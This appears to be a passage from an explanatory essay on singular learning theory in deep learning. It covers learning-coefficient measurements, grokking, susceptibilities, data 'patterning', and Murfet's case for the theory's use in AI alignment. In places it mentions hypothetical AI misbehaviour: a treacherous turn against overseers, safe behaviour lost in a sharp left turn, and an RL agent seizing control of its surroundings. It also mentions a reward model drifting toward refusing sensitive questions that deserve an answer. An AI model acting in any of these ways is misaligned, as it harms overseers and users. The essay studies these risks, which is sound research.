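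An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came next then will come next again. The boundaries between stages are approximate, because the heads that later work together to do this start to connect during the second stage, before the change is visible in the model's behaviour.

When Murfet said that the stages were mostly invisible in the loss curve, Filan objected that they were "a little bit visible". Murfet agreed, but said that building a story on those bumps alone would have felt like "tea leaf reading". The LLC showed which bumps were worth investigating, and the researchers didn't need to know beforehand what the model would learn.

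The evidence is still a correlation from two case studies, and Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. Their other case is a transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Its LLC fell in two of its five stages, while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs and many of its internal scaling weights went to zero. The LLC of the language model also fell, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. These falls are hard to explain because, on the usual SLT account, one would expect the LLC to rise. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is an open problem.

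Murfet gave Filan only preliminary results for a larger model, GPT-2 Small, which he said has 160 million parameters. At a high level, the model seemed to go through similar stages.

### Transitions in part of a network

Murfet guesses that very large models go through transitions, but mostly local ones, which involve only some of the weights and some of the data. A large model learns many things at once. While one group of weights makes no progress on a problem, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling and never reaches a plateau. A change such as the arrival of in-context learning affects nearly everything the model does, so it might show up in the total loss.

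To test this, researchers need an LLC for part of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define one in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They disturb only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and freeze the rest. They can also measure the loss on a different dataset. They call the result the refined LLC, and Hoogland described it to Filan in episode 38.2.

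Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLC to the same two-layer model. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. An algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour. One type was induction heads, and another was heads that attend to the previous token. Most of the rest were "multigram heads", which memorise common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC had memorised more of these groups. Hoogland acknowledged to Filan that many other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

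The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but on computer code one scored clearly higher. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions suffered most. For the higher-scoring head, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as they had expected.

These results support the idea that different parts of a network develop on different schedules, but they do not show that each part goes through a phase transition in the Bayesian sense. Wang and colleagues note that the estimator assumes the weights are at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and they trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values.

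### The multigram circuit

Hoogland also told Filan that the refined LLC had helped find a new circuit, a group of heads that work together. Filan asked which tool the researchers had applied to what, and whether the refined LLC had in fact helped.

The researchers had reason to look for cooperation between the layers because, from about step 6,500, the two-layer model began to behave differently from a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. They measured the refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, as a rough gauge of how much information about simple multigrams each head held. After about that step, the value began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer, while it kept rising for heads in the second. The fall was surprising because disabling the first-layer heads still mostly damaged multigram prediction. It suggested that these heads were losing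 some of what they had memorised and beginning to pass information to the second layer.

Other methods confirmed the cooperation between heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to a second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets. The model then got worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the stage of training they had predicted. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. They also calculated composition scores, which measure how much a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to. The scores between the two groups of multigram heads rose together from about step 8,500.

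The refined LLC suggested where and when to look, and the ablations and composition scores established that the heads cooperate. Hoogland made a similar point to Filan, describing the apparent migration of information as "something that can set you off". Nobody has tested whether researchers using only the older methods would have found the circuit as quickly. Hoogland's remark that the circuit appears "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit" goes beyond this evidence, which comes from one small architecture that he said was still not fully understood.

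### Grokking and other later tests

Grokking is the clearest case of a sudden change in training. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, often much later, it quickly becomes good at new ones too. Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy can predict how long grokking takes. The Arrhenius law for chemical reactions suggests, by analogy, that the delay should grow exponentially with the drop in free energy that grokking produces. Of 500 small networks, 168 grokked. The fitted line sloped the way Lakkapragada expected, but the points were widely scattered around it, and the paper's formula implies the opposite slope from the one it describes in words. More seriously, the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference in free energy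 between them, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating barriers to future work. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report stronger measurements in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved. This fits the SLT prediction for two solutions with equal loss. But a standard measure of the loss's curvature rose and fell along with the LLC until grokking was over. The two diverged only afterwards, so the LLC added little information beyond the curvature measure during the transition.

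Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC in these networks, but the formulas do not explain the fall. With 1,024 hidden units, as in the experiment, they give at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one, the reverse of the measured order. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising figure treats half of the network as frozen and, as Cullen and colleagues say, a trained network may use fewer units than it has. The evidence for a drop in complexity therefore comes from the measurements. The transition also differs from the one the free energy formula describes, because the amount of data stays fixed throughout. Cullen and colleagues do not claim to explain when SGD moves from one solution to the other.

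Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that some compare it instead to the slow relaxation of glass.

Other recent work supports Murfet's general point that a flat loss curve can hide progress. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often learn part of a solution while their loss is flat. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a model that abruptly learns to predict line breaks, and reports signs that the model was escaping from a saddle point, where the loss is level but falls in some directions. Starting from smaller weights made this transition slower, which is the kind of dependence on initialisation that Filan had asked Murfet about. Such results are evidence for learning in stages, but a saddle-point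 explanation is about the path of gradient descent and doesn't need a posterior.

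## The argument that the theory can help AI alignment

Filan asked Murfet how, concretely, SLT could help prevent an existential catastrophe. Murfet's short answer was that it could give researchers better-founded tools for seeing how structure gets into neural networks. His longer answer began with what he considers the core technical problem of alignment, which he took from a 2022 blog post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares.

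### Deep and shallow patterns

Murfet learned the term "sharp left turn" from Soares's post. It refers to a feared moment when an AI system's abilities begin to work in many new situations but its good behaviour doesn't carry over with them. As Murfet restated the problem to Filan, the argument has four steps:

1. The data largely determine the structure inside a trained model.
2. Some patterns in the data explain much more than others, and training may write these more deeply into the model.
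3. Developers try to make models safe mainly by adjusting the data, and the patterns they add in this way may be shallow.
4. When conditions change, the shallow structures may break first, so the model keeps its abilities and loses its safe behaviour.

To support the first step, Murfet said that networks of different sizes, from different training runs, often learn similar representations, and that what they have in common is the data. This is suggestive, but many of these networks also share an architecture and a training method.

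Arithmetic is Soares's example of a deep pattern. A model that sees enough scenes from the world might learn to count, because counting helps explain many of them. Murfet also cited deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. That is evidence about the order of learning, but a pattern learned early might not survive a change of data.

The third step has the least support. It covers safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. Murfet thought reasoning and planning might be deep patterns, while the behaviour RLHF adds might be more fragile. But human writing is full of people judging, helping and objecting to one another, so decent behaviour could be a deep pattern too. Settling this would require a way to measure how deep a pattern is.

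Critics of Soares often object to his comparison of AI training to human evolution. Murfet thought they were partly missing the point, because the argument about data doesn't depend on that comparison.

Filan said it was not obvious to him how SLT would address the problem. Murfet then offered what he called "a motivating story", which is without much support so far. In this story, researchers train a network, which reflects its data, and then look for the structures inside it. This leaves them with a long list of circuits and no way to tell which are deep. Murfet hopes to add quantities to SLT, besides the LLC, that measure how well each structure would survive a change in the data. He considers this a question about geometry, and so within the scope of the theory, but he found it hard to say exactly how the answer would help with alignment.

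John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a simpler reason to care about phase transitions in a comment on the 2023 agenda by Hoogland and colleagues. Between transitions, a model changes slowly enough for people to extrapolate its behaviour. Those extrapolations fail at a transition, so transitions are the most important moments to detect. How much detection helps depends on how early it comes. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could foresee a transition. Murfet answered that in a toy model the learning coefficient changed before the network's performance did, but he didn't know whether it changed early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

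### Measuring the response to new data

Hoogland described two aims to Filan. One is to detect when a model is planning a treacherous turn, which means behaving well until it can act against its overseers. The other is to know when a model's evaluation results will predict its behaviour after release. Both depend on how a model behaves when its inputs change. Hoogland assigned such questions to the study of how the geometry around a trained network changes with the data, which he distinguished from developmental interpretability. He expects a qualitative change in the geometry to accompany a change in how the network computes its answers.

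Filan said that the work he knew from Timaeus was nearly all developmental, and asked whether there was anything to read on changing the dataset. Hoogland said that they were starting on it. He added that several early results suggest the LLC on a dataset rises with how much of it the model has memorised. For example, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had found a clean correlation between the LLC and the size of the task in a grokking experiment.

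In April 2025, Baker, Wang and colleagues published the first substantial paper, *Structural Inference*. They borrowed the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it measures how a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In their version, the influence is a small change in the data, such as slightly more code in the training mix, and the response is the change in some average over the posterior.

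This might seem to require a new posterior for every change in the data, but a short calculation avoids that. Adding more code to the mix lowers the probability of weight settings that do unusually badly on code. If those settings also tend to score high on the quantity of interest, its average will fall. The susceptibility is therefore minus the covariance, across the original posterior, between that quantity and the extra loss on the new data:

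susceptibility = −Cov(quantity, loss on new data − loss on original data)

Baker and colleagues estimate the susceptibility with SGLD, the sampler researchers use to estimate the LLC. Their main quantity is the rise in the loss when only one attention head's weights vary. This rise is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility roughly measures how fast the head's complexity would change as the data change. They can also calculate the susceptibility for a single token. After they subtract each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

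They tested the method on the three-million-parameter language model that Timaeus had already studied. A statistical analysis of the heads' responses separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. But a single pattern common to all the heads accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between types of head were in the small remainder.

A susceptibility describes the response to a very small change in the data, whereas Murfet's argument is about large changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also notes that the susceptibility is an average over a posterior around the current weights, so it doesn't measure what the network does when its training continues. This is the familiar gap between Bayesian learning and SGD.

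### Choosing data to get a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network, researchers can also start from the effect they want and solve for the change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change in the data d*h* changes the measured quantities by χd*h*. A generalised inverse of χ then gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired effect.

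In their first experiment, the researchers changed how much each token counted in training according to how strongly it engaged the induction circuit. When the most relevant tokens were not counted, induction heads hardly formed. When those tokens counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and the models often had three of them instead of one or two. The more useful result is that the susceptibilities picked out the right tokens, since a model would be expected not to learn a pattern that was removed from its data.

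The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. Their training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model could therefore get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets, since the two rules differ only on these missing strings. Of 100 models trained on the original data, most learned to count, and the average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%.

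Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, since the posterior gives more weight to the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. After they added many strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, all 100 new models learned to count. Another set of examples, meant to favour nesting, raised the average accuracy only to 50%, so the method worked much better for counting, the unwanted solution. They had meant the second set to make counting more complex, but it worked by lowering the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting.

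They found these examples by comparing models that had learned to nest with models that had learned to count, which they told apart by testing them on the missing strings. A developer worried about a treacherous turn would have no such test, and might have no trustworthy model for comparison. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that someone must first specify which structures are desirable, and they describe the uses in alignment as prospective.

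Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a practical problem in a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones, but they tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this with pairs of correct and wrong answers. The more elaborate answer is correct in Easy pairs and wrong in Hard pairs. Wang and colleagues calculated how each of about 75,000 training examples affected the losses on these pairs, reweighted the examples and trained the model again. They tried a coarse target with three losses and a finer one with fifteen that separated subjects such as mathematics and safety.

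| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Coarse target | Fine target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Hard pairs | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Easy pairs on sensitive questions that deserve an answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on the Hard pairs, and both targets brought it above chance. But the coarse target also made the model almost as likely to prefer a refusal as a proper answer to some sensitive questions. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training examples in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had cut their average weight to about a quarter of normal. Restoring it to normal removed about two-thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

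This is an advance on the toy experiments, and it includes a useful diagnosis of what went wrong. The weights also transferred to smaller and larger models of the same family, although they had much less effect on a model from another family. But the experiment targeted losses on a benchmark that already exposed the bias, and the improvement was measured on the same benchmark. The experiment also didn't target a circuit or any other internal structure, although Wang and Murfet had presented the ability to do so as patterning's advantage over ordinary data selection. The changes to the data were also far too large for the theory to guarantee the result. Wang and colleagues say the theory supplies a direction for the change, and that it is an empirical finding that this direction is useful for changes this large.

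### Which solutions training prefers

Filan raised a second way SLT might help, which concerns inductive bias, the kind of solution training tends to find when several would fit the data. People who worry about AI often argue about this. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have reasoned about it by analogy with theories that favour short computer programs. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that such arguments make training sound more frightening than the evidence warrants. Murfet told Filan that both sides were partly right, because the analogy was a good reason to run experiments but nobody knew whether SGD favours short programs.

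In the post "Simple versus Short", Murfet argued that even a Bayesian learner does not simply favour the shortest program. His example is a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads its program from a tape) that has some chance of misreading each symbol. The chances of error are the model's parameters, and the correct program is the point where they are all zero.

Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with a small probability *e*. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong output grows in proportion to *e*. The loss in the example is a squared error, so it grows like *e*², and the symbol adds ½ to the LLC. If the program can recover from any single misreading, it takes at least two to spoil the output, so the probability of a wrong output grows no faster than *e*² and the loss no faster than *e*⁴. The symbol then adds at most ¼, though Murfet's post gives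 a looser limit of ⅓. The posterior will therefore give more weight to a program that corrects errors than to an equally accurate program of the same length that doesn't. It can also give more weight to a somewhat longer program than to a shorter one if the longer one is robust enough.

Murfet did not mean the machine as a model of a neural network, but he saw a possible parallel in "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another head fails. He also speculated that a similar bias might lead an agent trained by reinforcement learning to make its environment safe for its own mistakes. That would matter for alignment because an agent could do this by taking control of its surroundings. He mentioned no experiment that tests this idea.

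Murfet told Filan that it was "simply wrong" to think of the posterior's preference as roughly description length. Later work by his collaborators partly restores the connection. Statisticians who use the minimum description length principle choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues (2025) extend the principle to singular models. They prove that some two-part code, which describes first the model and then the data, has an excess length that involves the LLC for large datasets.

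The two results are compatible because they measure different descriptions. Murfet objected to counting the symbols in a program, while the code depends on how precisely the sender must specify the weights. As Wang and Murfet explain, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when the tolerance on its loss is halved. A symbol that the machine can safely misread needs less precision, so it requires fewer bits even though it takes up just as much tape.

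None of this shows which goals are simple for a network to represent. Wang and Murfet illustrate why that could matter with an agent rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be simpler than "go to the cheese", and the posterior can put more probability on a simpler policy even if it earns less reward. They hope to use patterning to make such unwanted policies more complex, but so far they have tried this only with brackets.

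### Kosoy's reservations

Around the end of 2024, Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the 2023 agenda in the comments on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, calling it one of the most interesting in AI alignment. Kosoy thought few others try to understand deep learning directly with a mathematical tool that might be powerful enough. Kosoy's first reservation was that the agenda centres on phase transitions. Kosoy would centre it on generalisation instead, because alignment methods must keep working in new conditions, and because a universal theory of generalisation might help people infer human values from human behaviour.

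Kosoy also thought SLT lacked two pieces. One is an account of SGD, or of some other learning method that a computer can carry out, since exact Bayesian inference is intractable. The other is an explanation of what makes neural networks special among singular models, which is close to Skalse's complaint about the theory. Kosoy wrote that with both pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

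None of the agenda's four proposers had replied in the review's comments by September 2025. Their later work on susceptibilities and patterning has moved in the direction Kosoy recommended, since it is about data and generalisation and does not depend on phase transitions. The two missing pieces are harder to supply, and Wang and Murfet still describe the correspondence between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis, though they count their experiments as evidence for it. Other researchers doubt the link to alignment. One who posts on LessWrong as kh added to a list of claims about how neural networks learn that learning theory looks "unfortunately hard to make relevant to ai alignment".

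### Could the theory speed up AI?

A better theory of deep learning might help people build dangerous systems as much as it helps them make systems safe. Filan asked Murfet why people who worry about AI shouldn't stay away from such theory. Murfet said he had discussed the question with many people and was still very uncertain. He said theory is especially hard to judge in advance, because one insight can suddenly lead to many others, and warned that his answer might look foolish within six months.

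He thought the theory's effect on AI progress depended on whether current methods would get stuck. If they lack some deep insight, a theory of how data shape structure could supply it and lead to better architectures. If they already have what they need, dangerous systems will arrive at about the same time with or without SLT. On balance, he favoured going ahead with the research. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face doom and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it.

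Filan pointed out that alignment, like capabilities, might be stuck for lack of theory, which gives four cases. If only alignment needs theory, people should work on theory. If only capabilities need it, they should want less of it. If both need it, or neither does, they have to compare how much theory would speed up each one. Murfet liked this framing and leaned towards the first case. He said AI capabilities had advanced with essentially no theory, whereas experiments had not yet helped alignment tremendously.

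Murfet suspected that many researchers were too optimistic about alignment because they credited deep learning's success to their own cleverness. He thought deep learning had succeeded because it was fairly easy, so its success didn't show that they could solve a different kind of problem. Filan doubted this explanation, because he often heard deep learning researchers say that machines "just want to learn". As he understood Belrose, Pope and Matthew Barnett, they were optimistic because they thought the key to alignment was already in the data and people only had to find a way to use it.

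Filan's objection bears on Murfet's argument as well as on the psychology of optimists. If Filan has described the optimists correctly, they accept Murfet's first step, that data determine structure, but reject his third, that the patterns behind good behaviour are shallow. They would then disagree with Murfet about the thing he hopes to measure.

Murfet said he would reconsider if capabilities seemed blocked while experimental work was making real progress on alignment. Capabilities have not stalled. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, has been growing about tenfold a year. By Murfet's reasoning, this makes it less likely that SLT will supply a missing insight that dangerous systems depend on.

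Patterning could improve a model's abilities as well as its behaviour, because it reweights data to lower the loss on a chosen benchmark. This concern did not come up in the interview. Samin had asked in 2023 whether predicting transitions would advance capabilities, but Murfet did not answer that part of the question.

The same concern arises at Resolution, which Murfet and Hoogland have joined and which aims to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, researchers announcing their move there say they were worried that this work might also improve AI capabilities. Their best guess is that Resolution will use existing capabilities and avoid research that might improve general-purpose ones, but they do not mean their joining to endorse everything else the organisation does.
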